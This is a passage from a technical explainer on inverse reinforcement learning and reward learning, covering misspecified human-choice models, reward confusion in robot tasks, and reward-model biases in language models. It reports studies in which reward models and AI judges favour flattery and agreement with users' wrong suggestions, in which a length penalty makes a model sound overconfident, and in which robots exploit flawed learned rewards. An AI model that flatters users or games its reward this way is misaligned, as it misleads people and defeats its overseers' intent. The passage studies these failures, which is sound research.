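IRL can also go wrong when rewards are delayed. Most IRL methods assume that people multiply a reward by γ for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research that favours hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d days away by 1 + kd. Suppose a driver with k = 1 needs winter tyres, and fitting them gives a reward of −6 on the day and 14 the day after. To the driver, fitting them today is worth −6 + 14/2 = 1, and fitting them tomorrow is worth −6/2 + 14/3 ≈ 1.67. The driver therefore puts it off, makes the same calculation the next morning, and ends up fitting the tyres on the last day before the frost.

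A driver with a constant γ would never do this. Delay multiplies the value of the whole job by γ, which can't change its sign, so an optimal driver does the job at once or not at all. An observer who assumes optimal choice with γ = 0.9 concludes on the first day that the benefit is below 6.7, less than half its true value. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice updates more gradually, but still takes each day of delay as further evidence that the driver doesn't care about tyres. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman addressed this problem in 2016 by building an approximation of hyperbolic discounting into the behavioural model.

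A model can also predict someone's behaviour well and be wrong about what they want. A long-term smoker might carry on smoking even if offered a treatment certain to work, perhaps because he denies the health effects or expects to relapse. The hypothesis that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes, because they know things about addiction that his choices don't show.

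Long plans create a similar problem. Suppose a learner practises parking for 99 days to pass a test on the hundredth. A model in which the learner simply enjoys parking predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the test but gets two days wrong predicts 98, so an observer who chooses between them by accuracy picks the one with the wrong goal.

Standard methods also assume that people care only about averages. A risk-averse driver might instead judge an uncertain trip by

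(1/a) ln Σ p exp(a × minutes), where the sum runs over outcomes with probabilities p

and a larger a means a stronger aversion to risk. With a = 0.1, the highway is as bad as a certain trip of 14.9 minutes. A driver with β = 1 then takes the side streets on 72% of mornings, and a risk-neutral observer infers a liking for them worth 2.9 minutes. If the city opens a bypass that always takes 11.5 minutes, the driver would prefer it to the side streets. A planner with the inferred reward treats the side streets as a trip of 11.1 minutes and recommends staying on them.

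Finally, the observer may be wrong about which options the driver was choosing between. Suppose a tunnel would take 8 minutes, but the driver has never heard of it. A driver who knew about the tunnel would use it on 98% of mornings at β = 1. An observer who assumes the driver knows about it, and sees no tunnel trips, infers that the driver strongly dislikes tunnels. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the tunnel's reward falls without limit. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study errors of this type, which can be catastrophic. The gated road in Nottingham is the reverse case, in which drivers had an option that Google's map ruled out.

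### Which errors each behavioural model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of human choice are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. They counted an error as harmless if the learned reward had the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranked all policies in the same order.

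| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Tolerates no error | No guarantee even without error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Tolerates any behaviour in which the best actions are the most frequent and no action has zero probability | Tolerates only an error in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Tolerates a set of behaviours with no simple description | Tolerates only an error in the weight on entropy |

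An observer using the Boltzmann-rational model can misrank the worse options and still identify the best policy, which is useful in practice. Suppose the highway is the best road, the side streets are second and an unpaved track is worst. The driver takes the highway on 60% of mornings, the side streets on 15% and the track on 25%. The observer correctly infers that the highway is best, but wrongly ranks the track above the side streets. A planner that can always take the highway loses nothing from this error. The observer is not guaranteed to identify the better road for the commuter with the false belief, because that driver takes it only one morning in ten.

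An error in β is harmless only if the driver has the same β everywhere, because then it just rescales the reward. If we assume a single β for a driver who is alert in the evening (β = 2) and sleepy in the morning (β = 0.5), the driver would seem to care four times as much about traffic in the evening as in the morning.

### A nearly correct discount factor or road map

None of the three models is robust to any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, even if the learned reward only has to identify the best policies. In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought that a nearly correct value would probably still give a nearly correct ranking of policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this isn't guaranteed. If there is an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, the observer can't be sure that the learned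 reward is within any STARC distance below 0.5 of the true one, where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite.

The figure of 0.5 arises because two reward functions can fit the same behaviour and still be opposites at another discount factor. The observer gives the same answer for both, and since the two functions are a distance of 1 apart, that answer is at least 0.5 from one of them.

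For example, a driver can leave home early, losing some sleep now to get a good parking space one step later. The parking space has a reward of 10, the lost sleep has a reward of −9.2 and the driver's discount factor γ is 0.95, so leaving early is worth 0.95 × 10 − 9.2 = 0.3. An observer who knows the value of the parking space but assumes γ = 0.9 infers a reward of −8.7 for the lost sleep. The error of 0.5 is the error in γ times the later reward. If the rewards were 1,000 for the parking space and −949.7 for the lost sleep, leaving early would still be worth 0.3 and the driver would behave in the same way, but the error would be 50.

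The worst cases in the proof are of this type, with very large rewards that almost cancel at the driver's own discount factor. Such rewards are unlikely in a commute but more plausible in decisions about saving or years of training, where people weigh large sacrifices now against large benefits later. Long horizons also magnify the error, because a reward of 1 per day forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 but 50 at γ = 0.98. Published estimates of people's discount factors vary by much more than the difference between these two values.

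An error in the dynamics works the same way as the commuter's false belief. As with a changed environment, a limit on the size of rewards would rule out many of the worst cases, provided the true reward falls within the limit.

### Nearly correct observations of behaviour

Even an observer with the right discount factor and dynamics knows the driver's choice probabilities only approximately. Skalse and Abate prove that this imprecision can also be enough to reverse the inferred ranking. Their theorem covers every behavioural model in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy, including the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models. Under any such model, two reward functions with opposite rankings can produce arbitrarily similar policies.

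The proof uses rewards close to zero. Suppose one driver values the highway 0.01 more than the side streets, and another values it 0.01 less. With β = 1, the first takes the highway on 50.25% of mornings and the second on 49.75%. An observer would need about 150,000 mornings to be reasonably sure which driver is which, and any slight unmodelled habit could change the result.

For an ordinary choice of road, the reversed preference hardly matters, because a planner that picks the wrong road loses only 0.01 minutes by the driver's own measure. The STARC distance still counts it as a complete reversal because it ignores scale.

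Excluding small reward functions doesn't remove the problem, because potential shaping can add large numbers to both functions without changing any choice. Two rewards can therefore be large even when the preferences they describe are weak. A useful restriction would have to apply to the strength of the preferences.

The near-zero case is serious when a tiny difference in everyday choices reflects something important. Suppose two roads are equally fast, but one carries an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, which the driver values at −1,000. The danger lowers the value of that road by 0.01, so the driver takes the safer road on 50.25% of mornings. If a slight preference for right turns moves that figure to 49.75%, an observer who attributes the whole difference to safety infers a reward of +1,000 for crashing.

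### Experiments with wrong models

Hong and colleagues also found a worst case for continuous actions such as steering angles. Given a finite set of recorded actions, they construct a person who is slightly more likely to choose exactly those actions than the model predicts. The extra probability covers such narrow ranges that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions. However, the recorded actions become so much more likely under the person's true reward that the observer infers a very different one. Nobody would expect a real person's biases to line up with the recorded data this way.

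Their more hopeful theorem measures the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(true probability / model's probability) over the person's choices. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ the inferred one, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The constant c describes how sharply the probability of each action curves as the reward parameter changes. The theorem requires each probability curve to have a single peak, so an action that becomes less likely as the parameter rises can't become more likely again later. Hong and colleagues show that this requirement can fail even on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best for parameters from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between.

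Under the theorem, a better model of human choice reduces the reward error, but there is no guarantee of a small error when the model is poor. Given the commuter's true reward, the observer's model predicts the side streets on 12% of mornings, while the commuter takes them on 90%. The KL divergence is 1.6, so the bound allows a large error.

For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues limit the KL divergence to

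2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̃ the assumed one. With five actions, rewards of at most 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A model that gives a 1% chance to something a person does 99% of the time, in a choice between two actions, has a divergence of only 4.5. The formula shows that the error disappears as γ̃ approaches γ*, but it promises very little at realistic distances.

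The formula also helps explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions. Hong and colleagues cap the size of the reward and assume that the data identify it uniquely, while Skalse and Abate do neither. They object that the data don't identify a unique reward in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders.

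The experiments fit the encouraging theorem. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3, with a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated that chance or discounted future rewards too steeply. The observer had to infer the value of the goal, and its error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in the game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad.

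The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten, then changed the observer's model in steps from near-optimal play towards that policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

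This is encouraging evidence about real human mistakes, but the task was easier because only one number was unknown and its range was fixed in advance, which leaves little room for shaping or for rewards that cancel. The researchers could also improve the model by mixing in the policy that generated the data, which an observer in practice doesn't have.

### When irrational choices reveal more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared a wide range of biases by altering one part of Bellman's equations at a time. Their simulated people were variously noisy, short-sighted, optimistic, loss-averse or mistaken about how much control they had. The main test used 20 random MDPs with ten states and two actions each. The observer saw up to 30 recorded steps and used Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for 64 candidate reward functions. The score was the log loss, −ln of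 the probability given to the true reward, so lower is better.

When the observer knew the exact bias, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfectly rational behaviour, and optimism did best. This is because a rational person may act the same way under many different rewards, while a biased person's behaviour may depend more on the reward.

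In a driving simulation, for example, a car had to merge into a lane, and its driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four candidate rewards. The drivers who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead did the same unless they valued speed highly, in which case they left the road to overtake. The table gives the results when the observer knew how far ahead the driver planned. The last two columns come from a second inference method.

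| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability for the true reward | Similarity of inferred to true reward (1 = same direction) | Normalised return from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four candidates, 25% is no better than guessing. The bad driving was informative because the observer understood how it was bad.

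The advantage disappears when the observer has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference using a Boltzmann-rational model for every simulated person. The observer would often have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities. In one grid world, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. Using the Boltzmann model, the observer inferred that the two rewards were nearly equal.

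In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. The same was true of an observer who knew that the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. The people in these tests were simulated, and each had a single bias that the researchers had chosen. A real driver may be impatient, overconfident and badly informed at once, so even the type of bias is harder to identify.

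### Limiting the size of mistakes instead of modelling them

An observer can also assume a limit on how much reward the mistakes lose, without assuming what causes them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* applies this idea to several imperfect demonstrators who share a reward function. The observer specifies a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal reward, and the method keeps only the reward functions consistent with every limit.

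Let x be the value of the side streets minus the value of the highway. The commuter takes the side streets nine times in ten, so the shortfall is 0.9 × |x| if the highway is better and 0.1 × x if the side streets are. If the shortfall is at most 1.8 minutes, x must lie between −2 and 18. Suppose a second driver with the same preferences takes the highway nine times in ten, with a shortfall of at most 0.5 minutes. That puts x between −5 and 0.56, so the two drivers together narrow the range to between −2 and 0.56. This range includes the true value of −2 and excludes the Boltzmann model's confident estimate of 2.2, but it doesn't settle which road is better.

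The paper proves two guarantees for the reward functions that remain. One applies when the demonstrators' limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators takes each action in each state about as often as the best policy does. The other applies when no demonstrator is close to optimal, but each wrong reward function conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit. The observer therefore needs demonstrators who make different mistakes, since a thousand commuters with the same false belief provide no more information than one.

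Fitting a single reward function to all the demonstrators at once can fail where this method succeeds. The paper constructs datasets in which the first guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight, while the error of two standard approaches stays above a fixed size. One approach is a maximum-entropy method with a separate β for each demonstrator, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. Maximum-likelihood methods tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often, including their frequent mistakes. Experiments in a grid world and in training language models agreed with the theory.

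The observer still needs a way to set the limits. If the observer sets the commuter's limit at 0.5 instead of 1.8, x must lie between −0.56 and 5, which excludes the true value. If the limit is set at 10, x can be anything from −11 to 100.

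## Learning the wrong feature when features occur together

Even with a correct model of how people choose, an observer can attribute a person's behaviour to the wrong feature. In reward confusion, the observer learns a reward for a feature that merely occurs alongside what the person cares about.

Suppose that on 1,000 recorded trips, every school the driver passes has a speed sign outside it, and there are no speed signs anywhere else. The driver slows down at 82% of these places. Slowing costs the driver 0.5 in lost time, and the observer knows this. Let w₁ be the penalty for passing a school at full speed and w₂ the penalty for passing a sign at full speed. By slowing, the driver gains

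w₁ + w₂ − 0.5

With β = 1, slowing 82% of the time means that the gain is 1.5. The trips therefore fix the sum of the two weights at 2, but they contain no evidence about how to divide it. The candidates disagree at the first school without a sign:

| Weights (school, sign) | Predicted slowing at a school with a sign | Predicted slowing at a school without a sign | What a planner does at a school without a sign |
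|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 82% | 82% | Slows |
| (1, 1) | 82% | 62% | Slows |
| (0, 2) | 82% | 38% | Passes at full speed |

The maximum-entropy loop adjusts both weights by the same amount at every step because the two features have identical totals. Weights that start at zero end at (1, 1). But if the programmer records each sign as a 3 instead of a 1, the same loop assigns 1.8 of the penalty to the sign and only 0.2 to the school. This change of unit alone makes a planner with that reward drive at full speed past a school that has no sign.

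Reward confusion arises because the data lack certain cases. Another million trips past the same schools would not resolve it, but enough trips past schools without signs, or signs without schools, would. By contrast, no further observation of the driver on the same roads can distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, but those differences do no harm there. Confusion can do harm even when the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, since a school without a sign may be one street away from the driver's usual route.

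### Three robots with accurate rewards and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from comparisons. They used three simulated tasks:

- Reacher: a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target.
- Feeding: a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth.
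- Itch Scratching: a robot scratches a particular spot on a person's arm.

Each task had a known true reward. The researchers took a program that already performed the task well and replaced anything from none to all of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 runs of varying quality. They ranked every pair of runs by true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons without errors. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning trained a new policy on the learned reward.

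The network's input contained everything needed to compute the true reward, along with irrelevant features. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses, but the network also received the joints' angles and rotation speeds and the target's coordinates. In Feeding, the irrelevant features included the robot's joint angles and the position of the person's head.

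| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | True reward after training on the learned reward | True reward after training on the true reward | Success rates (learned / true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head, and the scratching robot waved the end of its arm in circles. In all three tasks, these policies scored higher on the learned reward than the good ones did, for example 277 compared with 124 in Feeding. Reinforcement learning had therefore successfully optimized the learned reward, and the fault was in the reward itself.

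More data helped in only one of the three tasks. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then to 60%. In Itch Scratching, the success rate never got above about 1%. In Reacher, accuracy on held-out comparisons improved from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true reward of the resulting policy fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In another task, where a robot runs and its true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, the confusion disappeared with the larger datasets.

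Tien and colleagues showed that the problem can occur even with plenty of data, perfectly consistent comparisons and all the relevant information in the input. They picked tasks in which they had already found the problem, so their results don't measure how common it is.

### Why the test scores stayed high

The held-out comparisons came from 60 other runs that the researchers had produced in the same way, so features that occurred together in training also occurred together in the test. Similarly, all three pairs of weights in the school example would predict a new batch of the driver's trips equally well.

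Optimising the learned reward then leads to situations the test never covered. Suppose a network learns the reward

−distance + 0.01 × speed of rotation

If rotation speeds in the recorded runs stay below 10, the second term adds at most 0.1 and rarely changes which of two runs scores higher. But an arm that spins at a speed of 1,000 gains 10, which may be far more than it loses by missing the target. Tien and colleagues found a small error of this kind in Reacher. High reward and high speed occurred together in the recorded runs slightly more often than chance would produce, and the network had learned a slight positive weight on speed. Reinforcement learning maximizes the learned reward, so it led the arm to states where this small error had the largest effect.

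The researchers trained one reward for the feeding robot on error-free comparisons and another on comparisons from a simulated person who made occasional mistakes. The reward from the noisy comparisons was closer to the true reward on the recorded states, at a distance of 0.136 compared with 0.165. But it was further away on the states that the robots reached after training, at 0.164 compared with 0.130, so a researcher who tested the two rewards only on recorded data would have picked the worse one.

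In Reacher, removing the irrelevant features greatly increased the true reward, almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help in Feeding, where the network had learned the wrong function of a relevant feature. The true reward in Feeding contains −|d|, where d is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of it and positive behind it. This term is highest at the mouth. In nearly all the recorded runs the spoon approached from the front, where −|d| and d are equal. A network that learns d instead is therefore right about almost every recorded state, but its reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth.

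Leaving out features is also risky, because someone has to know which ones matter. When the researchers hid the food's location, success in Feeding fell from 97% to 4%, as the robot carried the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward, also without the food's location, still succeeded 99% of the time. The robot could therefore do the task without that information, but the network couldn't learn the reward without it.

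### Ranking the recorded runs

In many applications the system can learn only from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds to study confusion in this setting. In three of them the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there has calm water exactly when it has succeeded, so a network may learn to reward calm water, which an agent can get by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, a misleading feature accompanies the goal in 90% of the training cases. For example, the keys the agent has to fetch are mostly yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

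To remedy this, their algorithm first picks the recorded run whose rank would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. A person then compares that run with a few others until its place in a complete ranking is clear. A run that beats the fifth-best also beats every run below that, so each answer yields many further comparisons without more questions.

The method had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks, with the same number of questions. In one of the water tasks, which also had lava to avoid, it averaged 17.7 compared with 8.7. The ordinary method's standard deviation was 12.8, compared with 2.0, because it learned the right goal in some training runs and the wrong one in others. The advantage was negligible when the task was to walk to a particular door, where every method did badly. Each method had only five training runs, and Chen and colleagues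 call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". They also expect mistakes in the person's answers to cause problems, since one wrong comparison can misrank an example of behaviour relative to many others.

The method also needs recordings in which one feature appears without the other. In three of the tasks, the 10% of training cases without the misleading feature provide these. If every recorded key were yellow and nothing else were, no ranking of the recordings could reveal whether the person wanted keys or yellow things.

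### Length, style and agreement in reward models for language models

Developers train language models using reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of answers. The qualities that make an answer good often occur with other features. For example, a thorough answer tends to be long, and an expert one tends to contain technical terms. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that, when a model gives a single answer to a prompt, potential shaping amounts to adding a number that depends only on the prompt. This is harmless because it raises the scores of all answers to that prompt equally, but a mistaken weight on length can change which answer scores highest.

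*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for such mistakes by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, the paper used 100 pairs of answers to compare the majority choice of three people with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models' choices differed from the people's on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the people's more than half the time.

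This may come from the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, answers with more of a feature tended to get slightly less human approval (an average correlation of −0.12) but clearly higher scores from a reward model (+0.36). We would expect this if the features tend to appear in good answers in the training data but aren't the reason people like them.

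Some of these preferences reflect people's own choices rather than confusion. The reward models chose the answer with a list in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, but most people liked those answers too, and the models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time. The reward models also favoured agreeable answers about as often as people did. If people do choose flattery, a reward model that scores it highly predicts their choices correctly, and any error lies in assuming that people choose what is good for them. The language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer more often than people did, in about 75 to 85% of pairs compared with about 50%.

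Newer reward models have some of the same problems and some new ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader of a standard benchmark:

- Length: they lengthened correct answers to school maths problems from about 170 words to 480. The oldest reward model scored the long versions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove a liking for length, scored them so low that short wrong answers beat long correct ones more often.
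- Confidence: all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of doubt.
- Agreement: using only questions that a reward model got right on its own, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion. The five models then favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases.
- Style: scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of these models.

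Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and expressed doubt by subtracting the direction in a network's internal activity that encodes each feature. This failed for agreement, because whatever reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. Users are often right, so agreeing with the user and being correct probably occur together in the training data, as schools and signs do.

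### Correcting one feature at a time

Correcting one feature can also move the problem to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a good reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. Average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the language model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had neither effect. Admitting doubt takes extra words, and reward models already score it low, so dropping it is an easy way to shorten an answer.

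They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction has worked, moved the problem to another feature or done harm, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The outcome also depends on the language model at the start of training. The proof changes only this model and keeps the reward models and test answers the same. A developer therefore has to train a model on the corrected reward and measure its answers, including for features that the correction did not target. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported all the evidence this requires.

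*BiasReducer* (2026) comes closer than most corrections. It learns a separate edit for each unwanted feature and chooses which edits to apply to each new dataset. This raised average scores on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, and training on the edited rewards also reduced padding and flattery. However, the edits could target those features, and the trivia example shows that the damage may appear in a feature nobody was trying to change.

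### Separating causes from companions inside the network

Correcting features one by one requires someone to name them first. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this. They assume that a network's internal description of an answer splits into a causal part, which is sufficient to predict people's preferences, and a non-causal part, which contains things like length and style. Their method, CausalRM, trains several components together:

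1. An encoder divides the description into the two parts.
2. A reward component calculates the score from the causal part alone, while a penalty limits how much information that part can hold.
3. An adversary tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and the training changes the encoder so that the adversary fails.
4. A decoder reconstructs the original description from both parts, so that the encoder can't simply discard information.

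CausalRM was right in 85.6% of comparisons of maths answers from datasets outside the training data, and a standard reward model was right in 83.0%. For dialogue, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with the length of maths answers (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03), while the other reward models tended to score long answers lower.

In another test, the researchers planted a misleading feature by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. On test data where the phrase appeared equally often in both, the standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than when it had trained on clean data, while CausalRM was only 1.7 points less accurate.

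These are good results, but the method can't guarantee that the features it labels "causal" actually cause the preferences. The encoder learns from the same comparisons as any other reward model, and its training separates features that predict preferences from features that don't. In the driver's 1,000 trips, the sign predicts slowing exactly as well as the school does, so nothing in this training would make the encoder put the school in the causal part and leave the sign out. The planted phrase was easier to detect because it was missing from a fifth of the preferred answers and present in a fifth of the rejected ones.

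### Recovering what a language model was rewarded for

IRL can also be used to infer what a language model's developers rewarded, by treating the trained model as the demonstrator. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested this with a known reward in *Learning from Failures*. They trained small language models to avoid toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward, and collected 20,000 pairs of answers from before and after training. Their method infers a reward that scores the later answer in each pair higher. It gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward estimate ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally, and requires a larger score difference between the answers in those pairs.

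To check the result, they retrained an original model with the recovered reward. About 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% using standard IRL and 4% using the true reward. The recovered reward was therefore useful, but not necessarily the same as the true reward. The version of the method that worked without toxicity labels was the best at telling toxic from non-toxic answers, but its STARC distance from the true reward was 0.82 to 0.85, worse than the 0.69 to 0.71 of standard IRL. According to the paper's text, this version had the smallest distance, but the paper's results table contradicts that.

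Patel and colleagues also prove that the stricter demand narrows the set of rewards that fit. But it adds no new cases, so it can't separate features that always change together. If the training made answers both less toxic and blander, a reward for blandness would also fit these pairs. The researchers chose prompts likely to produce toxic answers, and they acknowledge that the recovered reward is specific to that task and may miss other preferences the model has learned.

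### Exposing a confused reward

Ordinary test scores don't reveal confusion, so researchers examine the reward function itself. The simplest tool is the gradient, which measures how much the learned reward changes when one input changes slightly. For the feeding robot, the gradient of a correct reward would change sign as the spoon passes the mouth. Tien and colleagues found that the gradient of the learned reward stayed positive, which explains why the spoon ended up behind the head. In Reacher, the gradient for rotation speed was small and easy to overlook. It looked worrying only when they also plotted the range of speeds after the arm had trained on the reward.

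A second approach is to test the reward on altered cases. A programmer can check the penalty the learned reward assigns at a school without a sign, without anyone driving there. This is harder for written answers, because making an answer longer may also change its content. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would largely cancel.

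Testing altered cases finds only the features that someone thinks to alter. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the features. Given two answers and their scores, the language model describes in plain language what the reward model may be rewarding. The researchers then add that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Further training on the test results brought the pass rate to between 38% and 48% for three reward models, compared with 35% to 38% for explanations by the general-purpose model GPT-4o. Because more than half of the explanations still failed, each one needs testing before anyone relies on it.

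The explanations that pass can also help repair the reward. He and colleagues pick out behaviours that seem irrelevant to quality, add them to answers that people had rejected, and train the reward model to keep scoring those answers lower. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar repair for their five features, which reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Both methods create the missing cases artificially, like adding pictures of signs with no school nearby. Someone still has to decide that signs are irrelevant, because the altered cases show what the reward depends on but not what it should depend on.

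Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, have a person make that decision. In their example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs, and no dog appears alone. The recordings are consistent with stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object. The car shows the person its learned reward for a recorded scene and how much each feature contributes to it. If the person rejects this explanation, the car offers one from another reward that fits the data, and the person chooses the better of the two. The car then discards rewards whose explanations conflict with the person's answers.

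The person can see a low weight on "dog" in an ordinary scene, so they never have to imagine a dog alone on the road. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights, so one correct explanation from the person would determine the whole reward. In the school example, a driver who sees a weight of 0 for schools and 2 for signs can object immediately.

In the experiments, adding recordings stopped improving predictions after 128 recordings for weighted-sum rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, but feedback on explanations improved them further. In one game, coins and enemies had fixed colours during training and different colours in the test. The standard method earned nothing, while the learner given feedback on pairs of gradient explanations earned 29.1 out of a possible 29.3.

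The type of explanation also matters. Explanations that gave only the size of each feature's influence, without its sign, showed that dogs were important but not whether the car should stop for them. The method also assumes that the person judges every explanation correctly and that the features have meanings a person can recognise, which is true of "dog" but not of the thousands of unnamed numbers inside a language model.

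## Too few observations of rare situations

Even a correct behavioural model with the right features is not enough if the driver never faces the situation that matters. A commuter chooses a route hundreds of times a year, but a child may never run into the road while anyone is recording, so an observer with finite data learns more about everyday choices than about emergencies. How much a longer recording would help depends on whether the situation is just uncommon or one that drivers take care to avoid.

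### Counting trips and sightings

Suppose that on 1 trip in 10,000, something runs into the road and the driver has to brake or swerve. The probability that n trips include at least one such event is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If a situation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each trip, the chance of observing it at least once is 63% after 10,000 trips and 95% after about 30,000. A commuter who drives twice a day would take about 41 years to make 30,000 trips. For any small probability p, a 95% chance of at least one observation requires about 3/p trips.

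One sighting also settles very little. Suppose that braking is worth 1 more than swerving under one reward function and 1 less under another. With β = 1, they predict braking with probability 0.73 and 0.27. Each time the driver brakes, the odds in favour of the first reward function rise by a factor of 2.7, and each time the driver swerves, they fall by the same factor. If that reward function is true, the average evidence from a sighting is

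0.73 ln(0.73/0.27) + 0.27 ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ 0.46

in units called nats, which measure evidence as the natural logarithm of the odds. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20 ≈ 3 nats. That is about 6.5 sightings on average, which means 65,000 trips or 89 years of commuting. If the driver made the same choice on every trip, 6.5 trips would do. Even then, an observer who stops as soon as the odds reach 20 to 1 will pick the wrong reward function about one time in 20.

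It takes much longer to learn how strong a preference is. Suppose the observer knows that braking is better, but not whether it is better by 5 or by 10. The two reward functions predict braking 99.3% and 99.995% of the time. If the true difference is 10, a sighting provides only 0.0064 nats of evidence on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 465 sightings, or 4.65 million trips. Once something is in the road, the driver should brake in both cases, but the difference matters to a planner deciding how fast to pass a row of parked cars, which has to weigh a small chance of an accident against lost time.

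Pooling data from many drivers shortens the wait for rare events. The 110 million trips Google used to learn route preferences would include about 11,000 events this rare. But pooling assumes that the drivers want the same things. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a research project on what data the method needs, argues that people share many values, such as not hurting others unnecessarily, so data about one person can help infer what another values, but it also notes that values differ between individuals and groups.

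### Situations missing from the data

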